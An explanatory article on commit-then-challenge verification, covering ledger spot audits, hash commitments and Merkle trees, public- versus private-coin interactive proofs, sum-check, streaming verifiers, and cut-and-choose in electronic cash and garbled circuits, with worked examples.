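# Public challenges issued after commitment: verification with randomness that need not stay secret

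## What does it mean to commit first and be challenged afterwards?

A commit-and-challenge protocol checks a claim without going through all the evidence for it. The party making the claim first fixes its evidence in a form it cannot alter, and only then learns which part, chosen at random, it has to show. Cryptographers have built such protocols since the 1980s, election officials in Colorado run a version with dice, and researchers have proposed the same design for checking what a company says about how it trained an AI model. Unlike a password or an encryption key, the random choice can be shown to everyone, including the party being checked, as long as nobody sees it before the evidence is fixed.

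Suppose a bookkeeper hands over a 1,000-page ledger in a sealed box and says that every page is true, but page 417 is false. An auditor then rolls three ten-sided dice to get a page number (000 stands for page 1,000), repeats this until he has fifty different pages, and checks each against the receipts. The probability that page 417 is among them is 50 in 1,000, so the auditor misses the false page 95 times out of 100.

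That audit is weak, but it does give some evidence. If she knows the fifty numbers before she seals the box, however, she can move the false entry to a page the auditor will not open and pass every time. She could falsify all 950 of the other pages at no extra risk. To a bystander the audit looks the same, with dice, a seal and fifty pages that match the receipts, but it no longer gives any evidence about the rest of the ledger.

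Suppose instead that the auditor announces the numbers publicly after the bookkeeper has sealed the box. She learns that 417 is on the list, but she can no longer change the page. She can still refuse to open it or report a fire in the archive, so the rules have to count a missing page as a false one. Her chance of escape is then 95 percent whether the auditor whispers the numbers or broadcasts them. Broadcasting them also lets anyone who watched the dice check that he opened the pages they gave and not fifty easier ones.

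### Prover, verifier and soundness error

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, supplied the model that cryptographers still use. A *prover* makes a claim and may be lying. A *verifier*, with far less computing power, exchanges messages with the prover and then accepts or rejects. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a true claim gets accepted, and *soundness* means that a false claim almost always fails, whatever the prover does. Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, give both properties as inequalities, where *r* stands for the verifier's random choices:

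```
true claim, honest prover:    Pr_r[verifier accepts] ≥ 1 − c
false claim, any prover:      Pr_r[verifier accepts] ≤ s
```

Here *c* is the completeness error and *s* is the *soundness error*, the highest probability that a false claim is accepted. In the ledger audit, *c* is 0, and *s* is 0.95 because a lying bookkeeper does best by falsifying a single page.

The probability in both lines is taken only over the verifier's random choices, so the bound requires no guess about how honest or clever the prover is. As Goldwasser and colleagues remark, the verifier has to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses. For the same reason, *s* is not the probability that a ledger that passed is false. That probability would also depend on how often bookkeepers lie, which cannot be learned from any protocol.

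Repeating a protocol with fresh randomness reduces the soundness error, but this works poorly for the ledger because a small sample will probably miss one false page in a thousand. Getting the error below 5 percent takes 59 independent rounds of fifty pages. That is 2,950 openings in a book of 1,000 pages, so the auditor would do better to read the whole book. Practical protocols either establish only the weaker claim that few pages are false, or have the prover write the evidence in a redundant form in which one false statement causes errors on many pages. Thaler (2022), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, mentions such redundant proofs, which a mathematician can check with high confidence by reading only a few symbols.

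### Sealing a ledger with a hash

The usual way to seal a digital ledger is with a *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short string (256 bits for the common function SHA-256). Changing even one character of the file gives a completely different string. The bookkeeper publishes the hash of her ledger as her *commitment*. Later she *opens* the commitment by showing the ledger, and anyone can hash it and check whether the result matches the published string.

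A commitment is *binding* if the committer cannot change the content afterwards, and *hiding* if others cannot read the content before she opens it. The ledger audit needs only binding. A bare hash hides guessable content poorly. Someone who suspects that a page records a whole number of dollars below 10,000 can hash all the candidates and see which one matches. The standard remedy is to add a long random string to the page before hashing and reveal that string only when opening the commitment.

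Binding can fail too, because there are more possible files than 256-bit strings and some files must therefore share a hash. The commitment binds only because nobody can find two that do, a property cryptographers call collision resistance. Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007), in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, showed what can happen without it. In November 2007 they announced that a Sony PlayStation 3 had correctly predicted the next year's election, and they published a hash of the document naming the winner, made with the older function MD5. They had prepared twelve documents with that same hash, naming different winners, including Barack Obama, John McCain and Paris Hilton. They made the hashes match by computing eleven collisions inside invisible images of random-looking bits, one image in each file. Examining one file, even bit by bit, would not have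 revealed that the others existed. Each collision took less than two days on one PlayStation and one ordinary PC.

A bookkeeper with that skill could make two ledgers with the same hash, a false one to work from and a true one to show the auditor. She would pass the audit even if the dice were perfectly fair.

Thaler distinguishes a *proof* from an *argument*. A proof is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. With an argument, convincing "proofs" of false claims exist, but finding one takes an impractical amount of computation. A protocol that relies on a hash function for binding is an argument, so its soundness error holds only while the hash function remains secure.

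### Opening one page out of many

A single hash of the whole ledger is awkward for spot checks, because the auditor needs all 1,000 pages to recompute it. Ralph Merkle removed the difficulty in his 1979 thesis by arranging the hashes in a tree. With four pages and a hash function H, the bookkeeper computes:

```
h1 = H(page 1)    h2 = H(page 2)    h3 = H(page 3)    h4 = H(page 4)
h12 = H(h1, h2)                     h34 = H(h3, h4)
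                  root = H(h12, h34)
```

She publishes only the last value, the *Merkle root*. If the dice then select page 3, she gives the auditor page 3, h4 and h12. Without seeing pages 1, 2 or 4, the auditor hashes page 3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the published root.

If she sends a different page 3, with whatever accompanying hashes she likes, and his computation still ends at the published root, then his computation and the original one agree at the top but differ at the bottom. At some level, H must have given the same output for two different inputs, so she has found a collision, which was supposed to be infeasible. She also cannot present page 4 as page 3, because the left-right order in which he joins the hashes encodes the page number.

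An opening takes ten accompanying hashes for the full ledger and twenty for a million pages. *Merkle Trees Minimize Verifier Complexity in the ROM* (Christ, Korten and colleagues, 2026) proves that this logarithmic growth is unavoidable for commitments built from a hash function alone. Trees with more branches at each node reduce the work by a constant factor, and no such commitment can reduce it further. The proof treats the hash as a perfectly random function and the verifier as deterministic. Some schemes based on algebra take the same amount of work to check however long the list is. They are not obviously better in practice, since Christ and colleagues cite a benchmark on 1,024 entries, about the length of the ledger, in which checking a Merkle opening was 400 times faster than checking an opening from one of these schemes.

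When the bookkeeper opens page 3, she also reveals h4, a bare hash of page 4. This matters if the data are private, because the auditor can use the hash to work out the contents of a guessable page. The remedy is again to add a random string, hashing each page together with its own.

### Public coins and private coins

Garvía Bosshard and colleagues call a protocol *public-coin* if each of the verifier's messages is a uniformly random choice from some set. Each message is itself the coin toss, so the verifier keeps no randomness secret. In a protocol with several rounds, the prover sees each toss as it happens but knows nothing about the next. *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions* (2026) goes a little further and separates the coins from the verifier. In each round the prover receives a fresh random string and answers, and the verifier is a deterministic procedure. In the ledger audit,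 this corresponds to rolling the dice in the open. Anyone who accepts that the dice were fair can run the same procedure on the same record and must reach the same verdict.

In a *private-coin* protocol the verifier keeps some of its random choices hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a verifier that picks a random string R in secret and sends the prover only f(R), a value computed from R. A blind wine tasting works this way. The taster claims she can tell two wines apart, and the verifier tosses a coin to decide which to pour, then hands her the glass without showing her the coin. If she saw the coin, she could pass without tasting any difference. Tossing the coin later wouldn't help, because the toss determines which wine is in the glass. The bookkeeper's evidence, by contrast, exists before anyone has to choose a question, so the auditor can wait to choose until the bookkeeper has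 sealed the box.

### How long a random value has to stay secret

Secret randomness can differ in how long it must stay secret, and that difference matters in an audit.

A *key* has to stay secret for as long as anyone uses the system. For example, an auditor might use one secret number to compute which pages to check each year. If the number leaks, every later audit is worthless, and he may not notice. While it stays secret, no outsider can check that he computed the pages honestly.

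A *sealed seed* has to stay secret only until the prover has committed. Suppose an auditor rolls dice on Monday and locks the result in an envelope. The bookkeeper seals her ledger on Tuesday, and the auditor opens the envelope publicly on Wednesday. He should publish a commitment to the seed on Monday, or the bookkeeper may reasonably suspect that he changed it after seeing her books. This commitment must also be hiding. If the seed is a three-digit number, publishing its hash doesn't hide it, because she can try all thousand possibilities.

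A dice roll made after the commitment never has to be secret. The same goes for later output from a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes random values at stated times. When the commitment is made, the number doesn't exist yet, so nobody can steal it, leak it or bribe an official for it.

Babai and Moran (1988), in their account of public-coin proofs, considered whether humanity could agree on one certified random string, from a Geiger counter for example, and use it in place of the verifier's coins. They found that this can work when the verifier moves first and the prover only has to reply. It fails when the prover moves, receives a challenge and then replies, as in the ledger audit, because a prover who already has the string can take it into account when deciding what to seal in her box. For that case they proposed a generally trusted coin tosser, or a committee with at least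 one trustworthy member.

### The conditions the design depends on

Colorado's post-election audit has the same structure. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), most counties must upload two files, each with its hash, by 2 pm on the tenth day after the election. One file lists where every paper ballot is stored, and the other records how the machines read each ballot. On the thirteenth day, the Secretary of State holds a public meeting where people roll a ten-sided die to generate a seed of at least twenty digits. A published algorithm turns the seed into a list of ballots, and local boards fetch the paper ballots and compare them with the machine records. The rule's "risk limit" resembles the soundness error. It is the largest probability that the audit fails to correct a wrong outcome, and it may not exceed 5 percent for statewide contests audited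 this way.

The seed is public once it exists. The Colorado Secretary of State (2022) published the seed for that July's audit digit by digit, 63454660390103169462, and dice were rolled again for the 2025 election, according to *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (Colorado Department of State, 2025).

An audit like this works only if the commitment binds, nobody can predict or steer the challenge, and the order of the two events can be proved. In the PlayStation prediction, the challenge (the election) was unpredictable and a hash published almost a year ahead proved the order, but the prediction was still a trick because the hash did not bind.

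Prediction can be partial. If the ledger auditor used a one-digit seed, there would be only ten possible samples of fifty pages. Together they would cover at most 500 pages, and the bookkeeper could work out which pages no seed would select. A twenty-digit seed prevents this. Steering can also be partial. Colorado's rule sensibly has randomly chosen members of the public take turns rolling the die, but someone who rolled last with a loaded die, and could compute the resulting samples quickly enough on a phone, could still choose among ten seeds. That would raise the chance of escaping detection from one in a thousand to roughly one in a hundred.

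Proof of order is the easiest of the three to neglect, because the people who run an audit already know what happened first. An outsider needs evidence that the commitment existed by a certain time, such as a hash printed in a newspaper, and that the challenge did not exist until later, such as a dice roll in front of witnesses. Colorado's rule provides for the public roll, and the three-day gap leaves little room for confusion. But the hashes go to the Secretary of State's office, and the rule doesn't require anyone to publish them before the meeting. A voter who wants to confirm that her county's files were fixed before the dice were rolled has to rely on that office's records.

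## Does a proof lose strength when the prover can see the verifier's coins?

Goldwasser and Sipser showed in 1986 that, in the standard model of interactive proofs, a verifier that keeps its coin tosses secret can check no more claims than one that shows every toss. This holds even though some mathematical proofs seem to depend on a hidden coin, as the blind wine tasting does. But replacing hidden coins with visible ones can make the honest prover's job far harder, and it doesn't work for some verifiers that see their data only once.

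### Telling two graphs apart with a hidden coin

A graph is a set of numbered points, called vertices, with lines joining some of the pairs. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renumbering the vertices of one turns it into the other. A prover can easily show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the renumbering, but showing that they are not is harder. A graph with 20 vertices has 20! renumberings, about 2.4 quintillion. When *Arthur-Merlin Proofs* (Bun, 2023) set out the problem, mathematicians knew of no short certificate that rules them all out.

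Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found an interactive proof in 1986. Given two graphs, G0 and G1, it runs as follows:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose G0 or G1, renumbers the chosen graph's vertices at random, and sends the result, H.
2. The prover says which of the two graphs H came from.
3. The verifier accepts if the answer is right.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, H matches only one of them, and a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly. If they are isomorphic, random renumberings of G0 and G1 have the same distribution, so H gives no information about the coin and the prover is right half the time, however powerful it is. Twenty rounds reduce the soundness error to below one in a million.

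If the prover can see the coin, it can repeat the result and be right every time, even when G0 and G1 are the same graph with different numbering. Hiding the coin but showing the renumbering would not help, because the prover could undo the renumbering and see which graph the verifier chose.

### Counting instead of guessing

The public-coin proof of the same claim replaces the guessing game with a proof about the size of a set S, which contains every numbered graph isomorphic to G0 or G1. If G0 and G1 are isomorphic, they contribute the same n! graphs to S, but if they aren't, each contributes its own n! and S has 2·n! members. So the prover only has to convince the verifier that S has the larger size.

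This count needs a small correction for symmetric graphs. Three vertices in a row can be renumbered in six ways, but only three different graphs result, because swapping the two ends changes nothing. We can correct the count by counting pairs of a graph H and a symmetry of H (a renumbering that leaves H unchanged, including the one that moves nothing). The row of three then gives three graphs with two symmetries each, or six pairs. In general, a graph with *a* symmetries has n!/*a* numbered versions with *a* symmetries each, so the number of pairs is always n!.

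S is far too large to list, but the verifier can estimate its size with a random hash:

1. The verifier picks a random hash function h and a random target value y, and shows both to the prover.
2. The prover searches S for a member that h sends to y. It sends that member, along with the renumbering that connects it to G0 or G1.
3. The verifier checks that the member belongs to S and that its hash is y.

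The verifier draws this hash from a family in which any two different inputs land on independent, uniformly random outputs, rather than using a fixed function like SHA-256. *Lecture 20* (2025), course notes from the University of Illinois Chicago, uses one such family for this protocol. Each function in the family multiplies the input by one random number and adds another, using arithmetic in a finite field, then keeps the first few bits of the result.

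With five vertices, S has either 120 or 240 members. Let the hash have nine bits, so there are 512 possible outputs. It scatters the members of S over 512 squares, and the verifier names one square and asks the prover to show something that landed there. If S has 120 members, they occupy at most 120 squares, and the prover succeeds with probability at most 120/512, or 23.4 percent. If S has 240 members, they would occupy 240 squares if no two ever shared one. To allow for sharing, subtract the probability that both members of some pair hit the target:

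```
Pr[some member hits] ≥ 240/512 − (240·239/2)/512²
                     = 0.469 − 0.109
                     = 0.359
```

The honest prover succeeds at least 35.9 percent of the time and the liar at most 23.4 percent. One run proves little, but the verifier can run the test 300 times with fresh hashes and targets and accept if at least 88 runs succeed. The chance of accepting a liar and the chance of rejecting an honest prover are then each about 1 percent. Even in this tiny case, the hidden-coin version needs only seven rounds to reach the same soundness error, and it never rejects an honest prover.

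The prover sees the hash and the target before it answers, and it can search for as long as it likes. It still can't add members to S, because the two graphs determined S before the verifier tossed any coins. The graphs serve the same purpose as the sealed ledger in the audit. If the prover could choose the graphs after seeing the coins, it could try false claims until it found one that passed with those hashes.

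Babai and Moran reached the same result by counting symmetries instead. They treat two connected graphs as a single graph. If the two are isomorphic, the combined graph has twice as many symmetries as it would otherwise have, because the two halves can be swapped. The prover again uses hashing to establish the factor of two.

### From one example to every interactive proof

Babai introduced public-coin proofs in 1985, at the same conference where Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff presented private-coin proofs. He described them as games between King Arthur, who tosses coins in plain view, and Merlin, a wizard of unlimited intellect whom Arthur doesn't trust. According to Babai and Moran, Babai wanted the smallest extension of ordinary proof that would cover certain problems about matrix groups, while Goldwasser and colleagues wanted to capture everything that a weak verifier could check efficiently.

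Write IP[k] for the claims that have an interactive proof with k messages and private coins, and AM[k] for those that have one with k messages and public coins. Goldwasser and Sipser's theorem is

```
IP[k] ⊆ AM[k + 2]
```

so two extra messages make up for the loss of secrecy. The number k may grow with the length of the claim. If k is a fixed number, Babai's own results go further: any public-coin game with a fixed number of messages has an equivalent with just two, Arthur's coins followed by Merlin's reply. In principle, then, a proof of this kind could use the certified random string that Babai and Moran imagined humanity agreeing on.

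In the original protocol, the prover has to satisfy the verifier on one random sequence of coin flips. After the conversion, it has to show that a large share of all possible sequences would lead the verifier to accept. That share is, say, at least two thirds for a true claim and tiny for a false one, so the hash protocol can distinguish the two.

A prover that sees a coin sequence can tailor its answer to that sequence, as the graph prover did when it repeated the coin. Sudan and Sastry (2003) describe in *Lecture 12* how to avoid this problem in a protocol with one question and one answer. The prover first uses hashing to show that it could answer many of the verifier's possible questions well, and the hash also selects one of those questions. The prover must then commit to one answer, and a second round of hashing tests whether enough coin sequences would lead the verifier to ask that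 question and accept that answer.

The graph proof shows why this is enough. For graphs without symmetries, the verifier's secret randomness is one coin and one renumbering, which makes 2·n! sequences in all:

| | Graphs differ | Graphs are isomorphic |
|---|---|---|
| Coin sequences | 2·n! | 2·n! |
| Different questions H | 2·n! | n! |
| Sequences behind each question | 1 | 2 |
| Sequences that one answer can satisfy | 1 | 1 |
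| Sequences satisfied over all questions | 2·n! | n! |

When the graphs are isomorphic, each H could have come from either of them. The prover has to name one, so it satisfies only half of the sequences. This is the same factor of two as in the earlier protocol, obtained without devising a clever set to count.

In most protocols, some questions are more likely than others. Goldwasser and Sipser therefore sorted the questions into clusters by roughly how many favourable coin sequences lead to each, and sampled from the heaviest cluster. Each round shrinks the gap between true and false claims by a factor that grows with the length of the input. Leshkowitz (2017), in *On Round Complexity and Randomness Complexity in Interactive Proofs*, instead picks a cluster at random in proportion to its weight, which shrinks the gap by only a constant factor per round. She also shows that her method can't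 avoid such a loss. Both methods require the original protocol to have a very small soundness error, which usually means repeating it many times before converting it.

### Sum-check, a proof with nothing to hide

Sum-check, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised in 1990, needs no conversion to public coins because the verifier's messages are random numbers from the start. Many later systems build on sum-check, including GKR, a proof system for circuits.

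The prover claims a value for the sum of a polynomial g in v variables over all the ways of setting each variable to 0 or 1. With thirty variables, the sum has over a billion terms, more than the verifier is meant to add up. All arithmetic is modulo a prime p, meaning that only the remainder after division by p counts, so there are exactly p possible values for each challenge.

In each round the prover leaves one variable open, sums g over the remaining variables, and sends the result as a polynomial in the open variable. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the current claim. It then draws a random number, substitutes it for the open variable, and takes the result as the new claim. After v rounds every variable has a value, and the verifier computes g once at that point to check the last claim.

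A small example with p = 101 shows the whole procedure:

```
g(x,y) = xy + 2x + 1   (mod 101)

g(0,0) + g(0,1) + g(1,0) + g(1,1) = 1 + 1 + 3 + 4 = 9
```

The prover claims that the four values of g on inputs of 0 and 1 sum to 9. It keeps the first variable as X, adds g(X,0) = 2X + 1 to g(X,1) = 3X + 1, and sends 5X + 2. The verifier evaluates this polynomial at 0 and 1, gets 2 and 7, and confirms that they sum to 9. It then draws the challenge 7 and computes 5·7 + 2 = 37. The claim about four values of g has now become a claim about two, that g(7,0) + g(7,1) = 37.

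In the second round the prover sends g(7,Y) = 7Y + 15. Its values at 0 and 1 are 15 and 22, which add up to 37. The verifier draws 20 and gets 7·20 + 15 = 155, which is 54 modulo 101. It then computes g(7,20) from the original formula, gets 140 + 14 + 1 = 155, which is also 54 modulo 101, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 10. The true polynomial, 5X + 2, has values at 0 and 1 that add up to 9, so the prover sends 6X + 2 instead, whose values 2 and 8 pass the verifier's first check. Two different straight lines meet in at most one place, and these two meet at X = 0. If the challenge is 0, both lines give 2, so the new claim is true and the prover can be honest from then on. Any other challenge leaves it with another false claim. If the challenge is 7, for example, it has to defend 44 when the true value is 37, so it must lie again in the next round, where again only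 one challenge in 101 would make its next claim true.

More generally, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree in at most d places. A liar therefore has at most d lucky challenges in each of the v rounds, which gives

```
soundness error ≤ v·d / p
```

Here d is the highest power of any one variable. In the example the bound is 2·1/101, or about 2 percent. With thirty variables, degree 3 and the prime 2^61 − 1, the bound is about 4 in 10^17.

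A single false page in the ledger could go unnoticed among 999 true ones. In sum-check, however, a total that is wrong by 1 forces the prover to send a line that is wrong at 100 of the 101 possible challenges, so checking one challenge at random is nearly as good as checking them all. Sum-check can therefore work with few questions, and this does not depend on secrecy.

The answer depends on when the prover sees the coins. Suppose it learns before the first round that the challenge will be 7. It needs a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to the false total, 10, and which passes through the true value, 37, at X = 7. Working modulo 101, the line 36X + 88 meets both conditions. Its values at 0 and 1 are 88 and 124, whose sum, 212, reduces to 10, and its value at 7 is 340, which reduces to 37. The remaining claim is true, so the prover sends the honest 7Y + 15 in the second round and passes.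 Even a perfectly unpredictable second challenge won't catch it, because the second round checks only that true claim.

### What visible coins cost an honest prover

Goldwasser and Sipser's theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power. Real provers have limited computing power, and the conversion to public coins can turn an easy task into an infeasible one. In the hidden-coin graph proof, the prover has to say which of two graphs H matches, and a laptop can do that immediately for most graphs of twenty vertices. In the public-coin version, the prover has to search the almost five quintillion members of S for one with a given hash, and there is no obvious way to do much better than trying them one by one.

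Vadhan (2000), in *On Transformations of Interactive Proofs that Preserve the Prover's Complexity*, proved that the problem extends beyond Goldwasser and Sipser's method. Any conversion that treats the original prover and verifier as black boxes, running them without looking inside, must sometimes fail to keep the prover efficient. The prover in his example was itself too slow to be practical, which left open whether black-box conversions could keep fast provers fast. Arnon and Rothblum (2019), in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, proved that they can't always do so. This result assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, which most cryptography also requires.

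Their example resembles the wine tasting. Two programs, X0 and X1, each turn a random input into a long string. The prover claims that the two never produce the same string. If the claim is false, they produce the same strings with the same probabilities. The honest prover also has a third program, I, which recognises the strings that X1 can produce. The proof is simple when the verifier's coins are hidden. The verifier secretly runs one of the two programs and sends the output, and the prover uses I to identify the program.

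An efficient black-box conversion to a public-coin protocol can't exist, because it would give anyone an efficient way to tell true claims from false ones by running X0 and X1. Arnon and Rothblum build these two programs from pseudorandom functions so that no efficient procedure can do this. The programs' possible outputs are so sparse among all strings of the same length that nobody can find one except by running X0 or X1. An impostor without I could therefore imitate I by remembering every run and answering "no" for any string it hadn't seen. This would work in a public-coin protocol because the verifier hides nothing about its runs, so anyone could play both sides and judge a claim by whether the verifier accepted. The imitation fails against the original proof because the verifier sends a string from a run that the impostor never saw.

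It is less clear how much this matters in practice, and Arnon and Rothblum call such examples arguably contrived. A conversion that looks inside the programs might do better. One conversion that does this rewrites the original proof as a large computation and proves that computation with sum-check methods, but it makes the prover solve problems as hard as any in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. Hada (2004), in *A Note on Transformations of Interactive Proofs that Preserve the Prover's Complexity*, also obtained a similar negative result for unrestricted conversions, though under a non-standard assumption.

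Some protocols can also be converted while keeping the prover efficient. Arnon and Rothblum show that this is possible whenever the prover can estimate how many of the verifier's coin sequences are consistent with the conversation so far, though the new protocol may need many more rounds. If the verifier tosses only twenty coins, the prover can go through all of the roughly one million sequences. They used this to convert a test of whether a graph is close to bipartite. A graph is bipartite if its vertices fall into two groups with lines only between the groups. Protocols that already use public coins, such as sum-check, need no conversion.

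### When the verifier can read the data only once

At the end of the sum-check example, the verifier computed g(7,20) from the formula for g, but a verifier can't always go back to its input. For example, a retailer might send a record of every sale to a cloud company, keep almost nothing itself, and later want to look something up without trusting the company. In the simplest version, the verifier reads a stream of n bits once and then names a position j, and the prover has to convince it what the bit at that position is.

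In 2014 Chakrabarti, Cormode and colleagues, in *Verifiable Stream Computation and Arthur-Merlin Communication*, gave a two-message proof for it, adapting an idea of Ran Raz. If n is 2^b, there is a polynomial in b variables, of degree 1 in each, that contains all the data. Writing j in binary gives b zeros and ones, and the polynomial's value at that point is bit j. The protocol uses it like this:

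1. Before the data arrive, the verifier picks a secret random point r. As the bits go past, it keeps a running total, which ends up as the polynomial's value at r.
2. After choosing j, it sends the prover the straight line through j and r, without marking where on the line r is.
3. The prover sends back the polynomial's values along that line, in the form of a polynomial in one variable of degree at most b.
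4. The verifier checks the reply at r against its own total. If they match, it reads off the answer at j.

A false reply agrees with the true one at at most b points on the line, and the prover doesn't know which point r the verifier will check. If it knew r, it could send a polynomial with the right value at r and any value at j.

For about a trillion bits of data, b is 40. The verifier stores 41 numbers modulo 2^61 − 1, which take up a little over 300 bytes, and the soundness error is below one in 10^16. By contrast, a public-coin protocol with 2k messages needs at least on the order of n^(1/(k+1)) bits of memory and communication, according to a lower bound by Klauck and Prakash that Chakrabarti and colleagues cite. With two messages and a trillion bits of data, that is about a million bits.

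Klauck and Prakash had thought that their bound covered all such protocols. Chakrabarti and colleagues noticed that it covers only those in which the verifier's messages don't depend on the input, as in every earlier protocol based on sum-check, whereas here the line depends on j. They proved that for verifiers of this kind no fixed number of public-coin messages can match two private-coin messages, so Goldwasser and Sipser's theorem has no counterpart in this setting. However, the advantage is only in the number of rounds, because public-coin protocols also become efficient if the number of messages may grow a little more slowly than the logarithm of n.

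Hidden coins help this verifier because, unlike the ledger auditor, it can't wait. It has to choose r before the data go past, since it will never see them again. The point therefore exists for as long as the data take to arrive, and it has to stay secret until the prover has answered. It is also good for only one question. A second query with the same r would give the prover a second line through r, and the two lines cross at exactly that point. (Hidden check values in practical outsourcing systems have to stay secret for similar reasons.)

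All these limits concern proofs, which must hold against a prover with unlimited computing power. A verifier that accepts an argument, which need only hold against a prover with limited computing power, can do the simple lookup without a secret. It computes a Merkle root as the data go past, keeping one unfinished hash for each of the tree's forty levels, a little over a kilobyte in total. Later it can ask the prover to open as many positions as it likes. However, opening one position doesn't show that a number is the median of a trillion others. Chakrabarti and colleagues have a three-message proof for medians that also uses a secret point and needs no assumption about hash functions.

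## How does cut-and-choose catch someone who prepares faulty objects?

Cut-and-choose checks objects that become useless once someone looks inside them. One party makes more copies than needed and commits to all of them. The other party then has a random subset opened and thrown away, and both parties use the rest. The name comes from the way two children share a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses.

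### Coins that the bank must not recognise

*Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1990) uses cut-and-choose to issue digital money and credits Michael Rabin with introducing the method in the 1970s. A digital coin is a number signed by the bank, so anyone can copy it. In Chaum's earlier scheme, the shop called the bank during every purchase to check whether someone had already spent the coin. The new coins make this call unnecessary by carrying the owner's account number in a hidden form that becomes readable only if she spends the coin twice.

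The bank signs each coin blind. Alice, the customer, disguises the coin with a random factor before sending it and removes the factor from the signature afterwards, so the bank can't connect the coin with her when a shop deposits it. But this also prevents the bank from seeing whether she put her account number in. The bank therefore issues a coin as follows:

1. Alice sends *k* disguised candidates. In each one she has split her account number into two random-looking halves.
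2. The bank picks *k*/2 candidates at random, and Alice reveals everything inside them.
3. If they are in order, the bank signs the remaining candidates, multiplied together into one coin, and charges her a dollar.

The opened candidates are worthless as private money, because the bank has seen their contents and would recognise them.

When Alice pays, the shop sends a random bit for each candidate in the coin, and each bit determines which half of the account number she shows. One half alone reveals nothing. If she spends the same coin at another shop, the two strings of bits will almost certainly differ somewhere, and the bank can then join the two halves and read her account number. (A dishonest second shopkeeper could reuse the first one's string. Chaum and colleagues prevent this by giving every shop a fixed string that differs from every other shop's in many places.)

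Suppose *k* is 40, so that each coin contains 20 candidates. Two honest shops choose the same 20 random bits about once in a million times. Alice might try to improve her odds by leaving her account number out of some candidates. Each candidate she falsifies doubles her chance of spending the coin twice untraced, because one fewer bit can reveal her identity, but it also cuts her chance of passing the bank's check by at least half. Falsifying candidates therefore never raises her overall chance above one in a million, even though the bank misses a single bad candidate half the time.

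### Encrypted programs

Cryptographers later applied cut-and-choose to *garbled circuits*, encrypted programs that Andrew Yao devised in the 1980s to let two people compute on private inputs. Suppose the buyer of a house has a maximum price, the seller has a minimum, and they want to learn only whether the maximum is at least as high as the minimum. They write the comparison as a circuit of simple gates, such as AND and XOR. The seller picks two random keys for every wire, one meaning 0 and the other meaning 1, and makes a small table of encrypted keys for every gate. Someone who holds one key for each of a gate's input wires can decrypt exactly one entry in its table, which is a key for the output wire.

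The buyer works through the circuit this way without knowing which bits the keys represent, and at the end a table translates the final keys into an answer. The seller sends him the keys for her price, and he gets the keys for his own price by *oblivious transfer*, a protocol that gives him one key of each pair without showing her which one he took.

All this protects both prices as long as the seller garbles the right circuit. But the buyer can't tell what a garbled circuit computes. The seller could send one that outputs the first bit of the buyer's maximum price, and she learns that bit when he reports the result.

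Lindell and Pinkas (2007), in *An Efficient Protocol for Secure Two-Party Computation in the Presence of Malicious Adversaries*, worked out how to prevent this with cut-and-choose and proved their protocol secure. Other researchers had suggested the idea before, but a straightforward version of it turns out to be insecure. In outline, the protocol runs like this:

1. The seller garbles the agreed circuit many times, with fresh keys each time, and commits to all the copies.
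2. A random challenge selects half of them.
3. She reveals the keys for those copies, and the buyer checks that each one computes the agreed function.
4. If any copy is wrong, he stops. Otherwise he evaluates the remaining copies and accepts the output that most of them give.

An opened copy is no longer safe to use, because the buyer now knows what both keys on every wire mean. If the seller sent him the keys for her price, he could read the price.

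### Forty circuits, ten of them faulty

Lindell and Pinkas, in *Secure Two-Party Computation via Cut-and-Choose Oblivious Transfer*, later analysed a version that opens exactly half of the copies. With 40 copies, the buyer opens 20 and evaluates 20. To stop the correct copies from having a majority, the seller needs at least ten faulty ones among the 20 he evaluates. If she makes exactly ten, she escapes only when he picks all 20 of his from the 30 good ones:

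```
C(30,20) / C(40,20) = 30,045,015 / 137,846,528,820 ≈ 0.00022
```

Here C(n,20) is the number of ways to choose 20 copies out of n. Her chance is about 2.2 in 10,000, and even then she only gets a tie. The same calculation for other numbers of faulty copies gives:

| Faulty copies out of 40 | Chance that the buyer opens none of them | Outputs he then sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 19 correct, 1 faulty |
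| 5 | 2.4% | 15 correct, 5 faulty |
| 10 | 0.022% | 10 correct, 10 faulty |
| 11 | 0.007% | 9 correct, 11 faulty |
| 20 | 1 in 138 billion | 20 faulty |

The error with *s* copies is about 2^(−0.311s), so reducing it to 2^(−40), roughly one in a trillion, takes 128 copies. The improvement over the first protocol came partly from better mathematics. The 2007 analysis had proved only that the error was at most 2^(−s/17), so the same target would have required 680 copies.

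Under the majority rule, the buyer must carry on even if two copies give different outputs and he therefore knows that the seller cheated. Lindell and Pinkas explain why with an attack that needs only one faulty copy. The seller builds it to give the right answer if the first bit of the buyer's price is 0 and a meaningless one if it is 1. Half the time, the buyer doesn't open this copy. If he stopped whenever outputs disagreed, the seller would then learn the bit from whether he stopped. The ledger auditor could raise the alarm at the first false page because he had no secrets, but the buyer's reaction can reveal private information.

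### Making one good circuit enough

Lindell (2015), in *Fast Cut-and-Choose-Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries*, calls this situation absurd and removes it with a protocol he first presented in 2013. For each output wire, the seller now uses the same pair of keys in all the copies. As long as the outputs agree, the buyer sees only one key of each pair. If two copies give different outputs, he gets both keys for some wire, which he could not have obtained from honest circuits.

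The two parties then run a second, much smaller secure computation. If the buyer enters both keys for some output wire, he receives the seller's private input and can compute the correct answer himself. Otherwise he receives nothing. He takes part in the second computation either way, so the seller can't tell whether he caught her, and his reaction no longer leaks anything.

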